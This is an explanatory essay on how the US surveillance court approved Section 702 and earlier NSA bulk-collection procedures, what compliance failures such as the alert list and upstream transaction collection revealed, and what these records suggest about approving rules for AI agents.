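# What surveillance compliance records teach about approving AI procedures instead of individual AI actions

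## How a court approves surveillance procedures instead of individual targets

In procedure approval, an outside body approves the rules for a whole class of actions in advance, and nobody outside approves each action. Individual approval requires separate approval for each target, search or action beforehand, as a police search of a house needs a warrant. The United States has used procedure approval for much of its foreign surveillance since 2008, under a law known as Section 702. Its published court opinions, audits and inspectors' reports let readers work out what judges approved, what went wrong afterwards and how long it took anyone to notice.

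That record bears on whether approving a system's rules can constrain it when it takes too many actions for anyone to approve each one. In 2025 the government had 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702, according to an official estimate in the news summary *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If each target had needed a new court order that year, judges would have had to decide nearly a thousand a day, including weekends. AI agents raise the same difficulty. These are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction at each step. Nobody could approve every step, and governments increasingly regulate the developers of such systems through their procedures.

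### From individual orders to yearly approval

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which at first approved surveillance of individual targets. The court now reviews both surveillance applications and procedures, mostly in secret.

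A traditional order under Title I of FISA concerns one target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes what an application must contain. An official names or describes the target, swears to the facts that justify the surveillance, describes the information sought, proposes rules for protecting Americans' information and states how long the surveillance will last. The judge hears only the government's side. To grant the order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using or about to use the phone line or account in question.

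The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how the same kind of surveillance went back and forth between the two methods in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration had collected international communications without going to the FISC. When this became public in 2005, the administration sought the court's authority, and in January 2007 it got an order that let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link a communication to Al Qaeda or an allied group. When the order was renewed in May, the court took back that decision and required its own approval for each target. From the start, the case for approving procedures was about workload and speed. The administration complained to Congress that individual orders took "considerable resources" and had opened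 an "intelligence gap". Congress responded in August with a 180-day law that required the court to accept the government's targeting rules unless it found the government's view of them "clearly erroneous". In July 2008 it passed Section 702, which gave the court a fuller review.

Unlike Title I, Section 702 does not require the government to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, or to specify each place or facility under surveillance. But it permits a narrower range of targets than Title I. The government may target only people who are not US persons (citizens, permanent residents and American organisations) and whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. It still collects information about Americans when they write to those targets or the targets write about them. The agencies call this incidental collection, and much of the law exists to limit what happens to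 that information.

### The yearly cycle

The cycle begins with a certification, a yearly filing in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to approve a category of collection and its procedures. The court's public *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) covers three certifications that the government filed on 17 January 2025, each for a different group of subjects. Officials swore that a significant purpose of the collection was foreign intelligence, that it would run through American communications companies, and that the procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Exhibits to two of the certifications identified some targeted individuals and entities, but the court does not rule on each person analysts later target.

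Each certification included the same ten sets of rules. Two were targeting procedures, for the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, the only agencies that collect the data. Four were minimization procedures and four were querying procedures, one of each per agency, because the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also receive some of the data.

Targeting procedures govern whom an agency may collect from. An NSA analyst must judge from particular facts that a foreigner abroad probably has or will pass on foreign intelligence about a certified subject, and must write down the basis for that judgment. Minimization procedures govern what an agency may keep and share. Many of these rules cover raw data, which is collected communications that the agency has not yet put through the privacy rules on keeping and sharing. For example, the FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw data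 within five years of the certification's expiry.

Querying procedures govern searches of information the government already holds. Each search, or query, uses a term such as a name or an email address. In a US-person query, the term identifies an American citizen, resident or organisation. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and frame the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. The agency must also keep a record of every US-person term.

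The court took the full sixty days it had to rule on all this. If a judge finds that the papers meet the requirements, the court must approve them and give written reasons. If not, the court orders the government either to correct the deficiency within thirty days or to stop (or not start) the collection concerned, and the government chooses which.

Approval lets the government send directives that oblige communications companies to hand over a target's messages. A company may challenge a directive before the FISC, and the government may ask the court to enforce one. After that, the agency that wants the information approves individual targets and searches itself, without a judge. According to the intelligence agencies' own guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, three trained NSA analysts review every proposed target. The NSA then collects from the email addresses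 or other accounts that the target uses, and stops collecting from any account that yields no foreign intelligence. An FBI employee who wants to run a US-person query needs permission from a lawyer or supervisor, unless someone could die or be seriously injured. An NSA analyst who wants to search the contents of messages for an American needs permission from the agency's general counsel.

The National Security Division (NSD) of the Department of Justice audits the agencies' work afterwards as an outside check and reports violations to the FISC. Together with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it visits each agency that holds raw data at least every two months. According to the guide, the department reviews 100 per cent of targeting decisions and US-person queries. The auditors look for compliance incidents, which are actions or system behaviours that broke the approved procedures,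 whether intentionally or by accident, such as through a typing error.

Because the checking comes after the act, it matters how quickly violations are found and fixed. Detection lag is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery by someone able to report it. Reporting lag runs from discovery until notice reaches the approving body, and repair lag runs from that notice to a working fix. The rules allow some of this delay. The Justice Department must audit each of the FBI's US-person queries within 180 days, so an improper query can go unexamined for almost six months without anyone missing a deadline. The NSA has five business days to tell the Justice Department and the Director's office that a target has turned out to be an American or to be inside the United States.

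In the last step, the government reports back to the court through notices of individual incidents and a quarterly report. The court may add requirements, and it attached eighteen to its March 2025 approval. These included counts of FBI searches made solely to find evidence of crime and an explanation of why the FBI had not trained some staff who could see raw data.

### As written, and as likely to be carried out

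The FISC reviews whether the procedures are lawful both as written and as the agencies are likely to carry them out.

A court reviewing surveillance procedures has to consider what they will be used to collect as well as what they say. In February 2025 the court ruled on a fourth certification, the first aimed mainly at the international drug trade, and found its querying and minimization procedures deficient. Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a threat, but information about an American must be necessary to protect against the threat. The procedures did not state that stricter standard for searches about Americans. The procedures for the other three certifications also omitted it, yet the same court had approved them five months earlier and approved them again in March. The court distinguished the drug certification by what it would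 collect. The NSA could use it to target people with no tie to any foreign power, including minor players in the drug trade, and would gather far more information about Americans that had no intelligence value. A judge who approves procedures is therefore also accepting a prediction of what they will be applied to, and that prediction comes largely from the government.

The test of likely implementation had its clearest result in October 2018, when the FISC refused to approve the FBI's proposed rules even though it found them lawful as written. The FBI had not followed similar rules already in force, and the court saw no reason to expect better compliance with the new ones. It suggested that FBI staff write down why they believed each US-person query met the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the refusal on appeal (*In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*,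 2019), but on the narrower ground that the FBI's records did not show which search terms belonged to Americans. Because the government had to rewrite the rules anyway, the appeal judges did not decide whether the FISC had been right about implementation. They did accept that the handling of current procedures can offer "indicia of how proposed procedures will be implemented", and the FISC has relied on that phrase since.

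The court considers last year's searches because they are the best available guide to next year's, which a judge cannot observe. A violation is therefore evidence when the government applies for renewal, as well as a breach that somebody must correct. This gives the agencies a reason to keep their error rates down, but also a reason not to find errors, since the court cannot consider a violation that nobody has discovered. Much therefore depends on who looks for violations.

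In practice the court weighs the incidents together, and the bar for refusal is high. In March 2025 the judge reviewed audits of 19,364 FBI queries, of which 171, or 0.9 per cent, did not meet the standard, down from about 4.2 per cent in the April 2024 opinion. But late notices to the Justice Department rose from 63 in one quarter to 889 in the next after the NSA moved to a new system for reporting incidents. The government had also filed what it presented as a final notice, clearing an NSA tool that searched Section 702 data with identifiers chosen under a broader authority. The judge did not think the information supplied fully supported that conclusion. He ordered a further explanation by May, but still found that "on balance" the procedures were likely to operate lawfully.

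This can fairly be read as supervision working as designed, since the FBI's errors had fallen and the court kept pressing on those that remained. It is also fair to say that the court gave its approval while a question about the lawfulness of a running system was still open. Under the statute, the court judges a programme, and the FISC applies the Constitution in the same way. It asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable and does not require each search for an American to pass that test separately.

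### Who watches

NSD does most of the checking, and it is also the government's lawyer before the FISC. It files the certifications, and in 2025 the official who heads it signed them in place of the Attorney General. Most of what the FISC knows about violations therefore comes from the party asking for approval. This need not make the audits lenient, because NSD's lawyers must return to the same judges every year and need those judges to believe them.

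The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, is in a similar position because it joins NSD's reviews while its head co-signs the certifications. The Director and the Attorney General must also assess compliance every six months and send the result to the FISC and congressional committees. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the departments and agencies, may review compliance on their own. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body, receives regular reports and makes recommendations. One of these led the government to tidy its rules on lawyers' messages in the 2025 procedures.

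Targets do not appear before the FISC to object, so the court appoints outside lawyers, called amici curiae, or amici, to make some of the arguments a target might. Their influence varies with the case. Amici proposed the written justifications that the court favoured in 2018. In 2025 the two amici advised that the year's revisions raised no statutory or constitutional concern, and the court agreed. Amici answer the court's questions using the papers in the case, and do not conduct audits.

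Congress receives reports of violations, and until 2026 it also had a stronger check, Section 702's expiry date. In 2008, it set the first date, then set a new one at each renewal, and it used the renewals to change the rules. In April 2024, for example, it required prior approval for most of the FBI's US-person queries and an audit of all of them.

### What the public can read

The public record consists of court opinions, the government's periodic compliance assessments, yearly statistics, and reports by inspectors general and the oversight board. Nearly all of it starts out classified, and the government decides what to release. The opinion of 18 March 2025 came out six months later, on 12 September.

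The redactions in that opinion leave the legal reasoning fairly intact but hide much of the technical cause of violations, which makes it hard to learn why a piece of software broke a rule. A reader can see how many FBI queries failed the audit and that the failure rate in one field division was 11.6 per cent, but not which division it was. The redactions also cover the subjects of the three certifications, the names of the systems in which violations occurred, two whole pages on the monitoring of users' computer activity, and one of the eighteen reporting duties.

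The agencies say they have been unable to estimate accurately how often they incidentally collect Americans' communications. There are therefore error rates for searches, but no measure of how many of those communications are in the data that analysts search.

### The law since June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress could not agree on a renewal. Extensions of five years and eighteen months failed because some Republicans broke with their party. On 30 April the House voted 261 to 111 for a second stopgap, which lasted 45 days, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Early on 5 June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a longer renewal, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance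 authority on path to lapse* (2026). The repeal clause in the 2008 act took effect the next day.

Collection continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the act's transition rules, every order, authorisation and directive in force on the day of repeal stays in force until its own expiry date. Companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits, and the FISC keeps its oversight. The court had approved a new round of certifications in March 2026, in an opinion that remains unpublished. Collection can continue under that approval until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

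After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual Title I order for each target. Section 702 does not require a target to be an agent of a foreign power, so some current targets may fall outside Title I. Two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to identify the intelligence it would lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

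Attempts to revive the law have centred on the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702, and warned that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants a renewal before the new Congress sits because he expects that Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the law, opposes renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have urged Congress to keep it out of the defence bill and to require a court order for searches about Americans. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators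 had not settled whether the bill would include a renewal, and by 4 December neither chamber had voted to restore the law.

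## Bulk phone and internet records, 2004 to 2011

Before Section 702 existed, the FISC approved two large NSA programmes on the basis of their rules. The NSA collected internet records under one from 2004 and phone records under the other from 2006. These records were metadata, meaning information about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, but not its content. The NSA collected them in bulk, without choosing targets first, so most of the protection for Americans came from rules about which records it could take and what it could do with them. The NSA broke those rules in both programmes almost from the first day, and the court did not know for years.

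### The suspicion rule for phone records

The phone programme began on 24 May 2006 under a part of FISA that lets the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Phone companies had to send the NSA their call records every day. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009) specified that these records included both phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and codes identifying the phones, but not the subscriber's name or anything said.

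Nearly all the records concerned people whom nobody was investigating. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March that this alone would ordinarily justify refusing an application. The court had approved the programme anyway because officials had sworn that analysts needed a complete archive to trace terrorists who kept changing phones, and because the government had proposed strict limits on access to it.

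The main limit was that the NSA could start a search of the archive only with a number for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group listed in the order. This standard required specific facts that would persuade a sensible person, and it was lower than the probable cause needed for a traditional FISA order. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech, and the NSA's lawyers had to check that it did not.

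An analyst could start from an approved number and list every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then the contacts of that second group. The NSA called this contact chaining. A single approved number could give an analyst access to the records of a great many people. The court set the standard for approving numbers, but NSA officials decided which numbers met it, without the court seeing them.

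### The alert list

When the programme began, the NSA adapted a tool it already had for sorting incoming phone data. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which came with a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explains how this "alert list" worked. The list held phone numbers of interest to counterterrorism analysts. Software compared it daily with new records from the court-ordered programme and from the NSA's other collection. If a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American number, or the reverse, the software notified the counterterrorism staff.

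If the NSA had already found that the listed number met the standard for suspicion, the software could then chain through the archive automatically. Otherwise, the software stopped at the alert, and an official considered whether the number met the standard.

On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers. The NSA had made the required finding for only 1,935 of them, or about 11 per cent. It had therefore been comparing thousands of unapproved numbers with Americans' call records every day since 2006.

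The NSA's lawyers had approved this on 25 May 2006, the day after the first court order, when they agreed to written procedures for the alert list. They added a reminder that analysts must meet the suspicion standard before searching the archive. The order restricted access to "archived data", which in the NSA's ordinary usage meant data already stored in the analysts' database. The NSA checked records against the alert list before they reached that database, so under that usage the restriction did not cover those checks.

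Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Since the NSA decided where to put the records and when to archive them, it could have escaped the rule by searching them before archiving them. The NSA had also said that its lawyers' approval was unsurprising because the alert procedures resembled those it used elsewhere. To Walton, this suggested that the agency had treated the records like any other collection, although the court had allowed it to have them only on special terms.

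### How the court came to have the wrong description

The court could have settled the meaning of "archived" in 2006 if it had known how the list worked. Each renewal application had to include a report on how the NSA was applying the rules. In the first report, filed on 18 August 2006, the NSA told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the suspicion standard. The NSA gave a similar description in every later report, up to December 2008.

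A managing lawyer in the NSA's general counsel's office had written the first draft under a mistaken belief about the list. On Saturday 12 August he emailed it to colleagues and asked them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", relying on operational staff to correct his facts. The main operational reviewer relied on the lawyers to know which facts mattered, and thought the draft was legally correct even though it left out the unapproved part of the list, because no chaining could start from an unapproved number. Six days later, at a hearing on the renewal, a judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was accurate.

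The totals reported to the court were also wrong, because they weren't counts of the alert list. The 3,980 numbers in the first report and the 27,090 in the December 2008 report came from a separate table of numbers the NSA had approved for searching.

Alexander's declaration identified eleven NSA employees who, before the problem came to light on 9 January 2009, knew or may have known that unapproved numbers were on the list. Five were on the distribution list for the reports to the court, though Alexander cautioned that they had not necessarily read the description. More staff had received the alerts without learning how the system worked.

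He also told the court that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed that August after a full review, gave some reasons: the system was complex, the people responsible for its parts had no shared understanding of its full extent or of the court's orders, and attention had centred on how analysts used the data. Neither the engineers nor the lawyers necessarily knew both what the software did and what the court had been promised.

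The court's orders required three NSA offices to review the programme, but those offices also concentrated on whether analysts' searches of the archive met the standard, and overlooked the alert list. In April 2006 the NSA's inspector general suggested describing the alert process in the proposed court order, but the operational staff did not take up the suggestion. When the inspector general's office studied the programme's controls later that year, it did not test the list, because those staff had indicated that every number on it was approved. Monthly meetings between overseers and operators stopped in January 2008, when managers decided they were no longer necessary.

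Justice Department lawyers from NSD discovered the problem that day, when someone from the NSA explained the list at a briefing. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, and there is no sign that anyone had raised the problem. NSD wrote to the NSA on 9 January, straight after the briefing, to confirm what it had heard, and notified the court on 15 January. Detecting the problem took more than two and a half years, and reporting it took six days. The NSA then tried to limit the list to approved numbers, loaded the wrong list by mistake, and shut the process down on 24 January.

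Some NSA employees had known since May 2006 what the list contained, so one could date the discovery earlier. They did not report a violation because they did not think there was one.

### The government's defence and the order of 2 March

On 28 January Walton ordered the government to explain itself, and asked whether he should change or cancel the programme's authority, hold anyone in contempt or refer anyone for investigation. The Department of Justice conceded that the descriptions had been false and that the orders had not authorised the list, but argued that nobody had set out to deceive the court. Operators had followed mistaken legal advice, and Alexander had found no sign that anyone hid information from overseers. The NSA had also reviewed all 275 intelligence reports issued from the programme since 2006, and found that none had started from a number that was unapproved when analysts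 began chaining from it. The NSA was already lawfully monitoring the unapproved numbers under other powers, and the alerts had never left the agency.

This fairly answers the accusation of bad faith, and it means the list probably did less harm than it could have. But it does not show that the rules worked. The alerts at first hid the American numbers involved, but from January 2008 the NSA let analysts see them. There were also problems other than the list.

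Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training, and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. In December it reported that one analyst had not installed the new version and had searched with five unchecked numbers. It later found that two more analysts had used 280 unchecked numbers between about 10 December and 23 January, apparently with the new version. On 18 February, the day after the government filed its answers to Walton's questions, the NSA's own review found another automated tool that had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

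Walton concluded on 2 March that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He thought further action was still needed despite the NSA's new software safeguards, because safeguards against one set of faults would not necessarily prevent others, and recent fixes had failed even against the faults they were meant to stop. Until the review was complete, nobody could be certain enough that the NSA was following the rules.

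He let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital, but he banned the NSA from using the records for intelligence unless the court approved each search. The government had to file a motion giving the phone number and the facts that made it suspicious. In an emergency that threatened someone's life, the NSA could search first, but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. A few technical staff could still access the records to maintain them and test new safeguards. The renewal order of 5 March kept these rules and let only 23 officials run the approved searches, whereas the NSA had previously been authorised to give 85 analysts access.

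### Six months of court approval

For about six months, a judge decided whether each number met a standard that NSA officials had previously applied themselves. The agency, the archive and the standard stayed the same. Few cases allow such a direct comparison of procedure approval with individual approval, although those months were far from normal.

For the review that Alexander had ordered, NSA specialists in law, engineering and intelligence diagrammed the whole system, listed every requirement in the court's orders and checked each component against them. They found more violations. Some American numbers had gone onto the approved table without the required check by lawyers. Analysts' tools had accepted unapproved numbers if the NSA had matched them to approved ones. The agency had generally shared Americans' identities under its own rules instead of the stricter ones in the court's orders.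 It had also put unfiltered search results in a database that CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center analysts could open. NSD reported several of these problems to the court in May and June. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, the NSA also told the Justice Department on 30 April that analysts were still querying and storing records in breach of the rules.

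In its August report the Department of Justice said that the NSA had remedied the violations, mostly by changing software and improving training, and that the department would ask to regain the power to approve numbers. It also made a fuller case for the programme, saying that between May 2006 and the end of 2008 the FBI had opened 27 full investigations based at least partly on the programme's tips. Before the attacks of September 2001, the NSA had intercepted seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar in San Diego to a safe house in Yemen, but its foreign collection had not captured his phone number, so analysts thought he was abroad. The department argued that American phone records would have supplied the number.

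On 3 September (ACLU, *Primary Order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*), the court granted a new order and let NSA officials resume approving numbers. The violations continued, and that same month the NSA told the court of several more instances of mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid, 2014, for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On 5 November, Walton found that the NSA's new reports were not detailed enough to settle his concerns about its searches (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

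### What the comparison can show

This episode cannot show which method produces fewer improper searches. Before Walton's order, the NSA had turned off the alert list in January and installed a software block against unapproved numbers on 20 February. If such searches became rarer afterwards, either the block or the order could be the reason. The number of violations reported in each period does not help much either, because the NSA was looking harder in 2009 than ever before, and many of the violations it found came from old practices.

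The episode also shows the limits of individual approval. A judge can rule on a search only if someone recognises it as a search and asks. NSA staff had not thought that the alert list was searching the archive, so even if the court had required a motion for every archive search in 2006, they would probably have run the list the same way without filing one. The 31 analysts who did not know they were searching phone records would not have asked a judge either. Approval of the starting number also placed no direct limit on who saw the results.

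Court approval might still have exposed the false description sooner. If the court had approved every number itself, it could have checked the reported total of 3,980 approved numbers against its own files. Because the agency approved the numbers, the judges had nothing to compare that total with.

Besides changing who decided, Walton's order banned access to the records for any purpose and then listed exceptions, which left no room to argue about what counted as archived. A ban like this could accompany procedure approval too, so some of the order's strength came from how Walton drafted it.

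Individual approval may have slowed the work. The government's total count of intelligence reports from the programme had grown by about eight a month since 2006, but it rose only from 275 in February 2009 to 277 at the end of May. However, the alert list was also off during those months, and the two totals may have been counted differently, since the number of phone numbers in the reports rose from 2,549 to about 2,900.

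In February 2014, the FISC went back to approving each search term, except in emergencies. President Barack Obama had announced the change in January, after Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public. This time public concern prompted the change, rather than a newly discovered violation. The arrangement lasted until Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection with a system in which phone companies kept the records. Approving each term was practical because a search began with one number and software did the rest, so judges had far fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every target under Section 702.

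### Internet records outside the approved categories

The internet programme's worst failure came at an earlier stage, in what the NSA collected. The programme's legal basis was the part of FISA that covers pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which traditionally recorded the numbers a phone dialled and the numbers that called it. In 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the same law could cover bulk collection of internet metadata. She authorised only certain categories of metadata and required reasonable suspicion about any internet account that analysts used to begin a search.

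Redactions hide the categories, their number and most of the dates. But Judge John Bates gave a long history of the programme in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* dates the opinion to July 2010.

Before the first authorisation expired, the government reported that the NSA had collected some data without applying a limit required by the order. Officials who understood the order had not explained it properly to the people who ran the equipment. The government blamed poor management and a lack of checks, and denied bad faith. Kollar-Kotelly asked whether the NSA had also collected anything outside the approved categories. It had, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense replied that, according to the NSA's director, it never had, though the agency's inspector general was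 still looking into the question.

To prevent this from happening again, the government proposed that NSA lawyers examine a sample of the data at least twice in each 90-day period, and the court made this a condition of later orders. Throughout this time, the NSA kept collecting data outside the approved categories. In 2009, after the alert list was discovered, Walton ordered the government to check whether the internet programme had similar problems, and the NSA began another full review. It found improper searches and widespread improper sharing. Before the NSA passed on an American's identity, a senior official was supposed to decide that the information related to terrorism and that the recipient needed it to understand the intelligence. Bates found no record that anyone had made this decision before Walton demanded weekly reports, and as far as he could tell, the NSA had "simply ignored"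 the requirement.

Yet the review did not find the unauthorised collection. It ended with an assurance, quoted by the blog emptywheel, that the NSA had taken steps to "eliminate the possibility of any future compliance issues". The government then told the court that all the technologies in use had collected only authorised metadata. Weeks later the NSA's lawyers, whose office was responsible for the spot checks, discovered that the agency had been exceeding the approved categories for about five years, since 2004.

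Virtually every record contained some data that the NSA had no authority to collect, so an examiner with a correct list of the authorized categories could have found the violation by checking almost any record. Bates called it an "extraordinary fact" that the review had missed this. The government said only that the NSA had failed to turn its technical requirements into accurate descriptions for the court, and did not explain why the collection had continued for so long. Bates's most charitable explanation was that the failings identified after the first violation had persisted, and that lawyers and technical staff were still not talking to one another. He added that the NSA's own overseers had failed too.

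The NSA stopped searching the data and suspended part of the collection. The government drafted a renewal application without explaining exactly what it would collect or why that was lawful. Walton expressed doubts, and the government decided not to file the application. The authority expired in the autumn of 2009. Walton barred any use of the old data except to protect against an imminent threat to life.

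### Judge Bates restarts the programme

In 2010 the government asked to restart the programme and collect more kinds of metadata from many more places on the network. The NSA expected to create between 11 and 24 times as many records a day as before. The government also asked for access to everything the NSA had already collected, including the data it had taken without authority.

Bates approved most of the new collection, but he rejected the government's argument that information used to address or route a message could not also be part of its contents, which the law placed off limits. A web address can include the words someone typed into a search engine, and a caller can dial digits after a call connects to choose which prescription a pharmacy should refill. He therefore required each kind of data to be dialling, routing, addressing or signalling information and not to be contents, and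 he left out the data that he thought failed either requirement. The government's new request included every category of data it had collected under the earlier orders, so by approving most of the request, Bates made much of the collection that had previously broken the rules lawful in future.

Bates accepted some looser controls on using the data. Any number of trained analysts could run searches, provided that software blocked unapproved accounts, and the NSA could keep the data for five years instead of four and a half. Other controls became tighter. Findings of suspicion would expire after 180 days for Americans' accounts and after a year for others. Previously, they had lasted until the NSA removed them. The government had proposed training only those with direct access to the data, but Bates required it for everyone who received search results, because he thought ignorance of the sharing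 rules had contributed to the violations. He also required monthly reports on all sharing outside the agency, and a statement that an official had approved each release of an American's information.

At one point, the government proposed asking the court for approval each time the NSA wanted to share an American's identity for an intelligence purpose other than counterterrorism. Bates declined, saying judges were "ill-equipped" to assess the intelligence value of particular pieces of information. He was willing to consider changing the sharing rules, but not to apply them case by case. In 2009, Walton had taken on a narrower question, whether particular facts made a phone number suspicious, which is closer to what judges decide when they issue warrants.

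Bates could not approve everything the government wanted to do with the old data. FISA makes it a crime for officials to intentionally use information that they know, or have reason to know, came from unauthorised electronic surveillance, and a court cannot permit a crime. He let the NSA use whatever it had collected within the earlier orders. It could use other data only if it had no reason to know that the data came from unauthorised surveillance, and Bates warned it not to stay ignorant on purpose. He considered banning the use of that data too, to encourage more care in future, but reluctantly allowed it, relying on the government's claim that it needed the data and on personal assurances from senior officials.

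Bates acknowledged that the history of false statements gave him pause. He approved a larger programme because, after questioning officials and technical representatives, he believed he finally had an accurate description of the equipment and the data it collected. He had examined the matter more closely than the court had when it accepted the earlier assurances. But the description still came from the agency that had been wrong for five years, and the court had no technical staff of its own at the NSA to check it.

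The NSA ended the programme in 2011 after an internal review found that it was not achieving its purpose, according to the Benton Institute's *Surveillance Court Judge Criticized NSA 'Overcollection' of Data*. That year Bates also ruled on another misdescribed system, the NSA's upstream collection of internet communications under Section 702.

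## Internet collection that captured more than the rules assumed, 2008 to 2017

Under Section 702 the NSA collected internet messages in two ways. It got most of them from internet companies, which handed over the messages of accounts the NSA specified. It took the rest from the internet's main cables, which it called upstream collection. In 2011 upstream collection supplied only about 9 per cent of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA acquired each year under Section 702. The government valued it because it could capture some messages the NSA could not get any other way.

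### Messages that travel together

An email company can look up an account and copy its messages. Equipment on a cable can only scan passing traffic, so the NSA set it to search for a target's email address or other identifier. The equipment captured messages to and from the target, but also what the agencies called "about" messages, which were messages between other people that contained the identifier.

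The government had told the court that the NSA collected these messages one at a time, but the equipment captured whole "transactions". A transaction is a set of data packets that a device can read together. It may hold one message or many, as when a webmail service sends a page of someone's emails to the screen at once. If a target's identifier appeared anywhere in the transaction, the equipment took all of it, and it generally could not distinguish a single message from a bundle. If someone in Chicago had one email that mentioned a target, the NSA could therefore have collected a whole page of unrelated emails with it.

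The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned of this from a government letter of 2 May 2011, titled a "clarification", while it was reviewing that year's certifications. In the court's opinion of 3 October 2011, Judge Bates wrote that the news "fundamentally alters" the court's understanding of what it had approved. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the first Section 702 approval in 2008. Bates added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The other two concerned the bulk phone and internet records.

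According to a 2012 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the wrong description dates back to 2006. The government was therefore giving it during the months in 2007 when judges approved each target themselves, and their closer involvement does not seem to have exposed the error. A judge deciding whether someone is a proper target has no particular reason to ask how a device on a cable divides up traffic.

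### From 50,440 transactions to a yearly estimate

The law forbids the NSA from intentionally acquiring a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. Bates called such messages wholly domestic. The court had believed the NSA's filters would keep them out except in "theoretically possible" cases, and the government had said the NSA had never found one in its upstream data.

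On 8 July the court told Justice Department officials that it might be unable to approve this part of the collection. NSA staff then examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions the agency had collected upstream between January and June 2011. About 90 per cent were single messages, and 5,081 were bundles, ten of which contained at least one wholly domestic message.

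The NSA had sampled about one transaction in 263, so ten bundles in the sample suggest about 2,630 in the six months, or 5,300 a year. But ten is a small count, and another random sample could easily have produced a different one, so the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965 for the six months. That is equivalent to finding about four to nineteen in the sample. Bates doubled the range and rounded it to 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

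He also wanted to know how many bundles exposed Americans who had nothing to do with a target. That depended on the "active user", the person whose account was sending or receiving the bundle. Every message in a bundle was to or from the target if the target was the active user, but if the active user was someone else, perhaps only one message had any connection with the target.

| Bundles in the sample | Number found | Estimated number a year |
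|---|---|---|
| Containing a wholly domestic message | 10 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Active user in the United States and not a target | 17 (including the 10 above) | 7,000 to 8,000 |
| Active user's identity or location unknown | 224 | 97,000 to 140,000 |
| Active user abroad and not a target | 2,668 | 1.3 to 1.4 million |

The NSA asked the court to presume that the 224 unresolved bundles contained no wholly domestic messages. Bates accepted that the number was probably small, but not that it was zero. He pointed out that if only 1 per cent of the bundles in the last row held one message involving an American or someone in the United States, that would add more than 10,000 such messages a year.

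His estimate for single messages is much less certain. The reviewers had stopped examining a transaction once they knew it held only one message, so they had not counted how many of these messages were wholly domestic. When the court asked, the NSA said only that the proportion should be no higher than among bundles. Bates calculated that at the rate for bundles, 10 out of 5,081 or 0.197 per cent, about 23,000 of the 11.9 million single messages collected in six months would be wholly domestic, or 46,000 a year.

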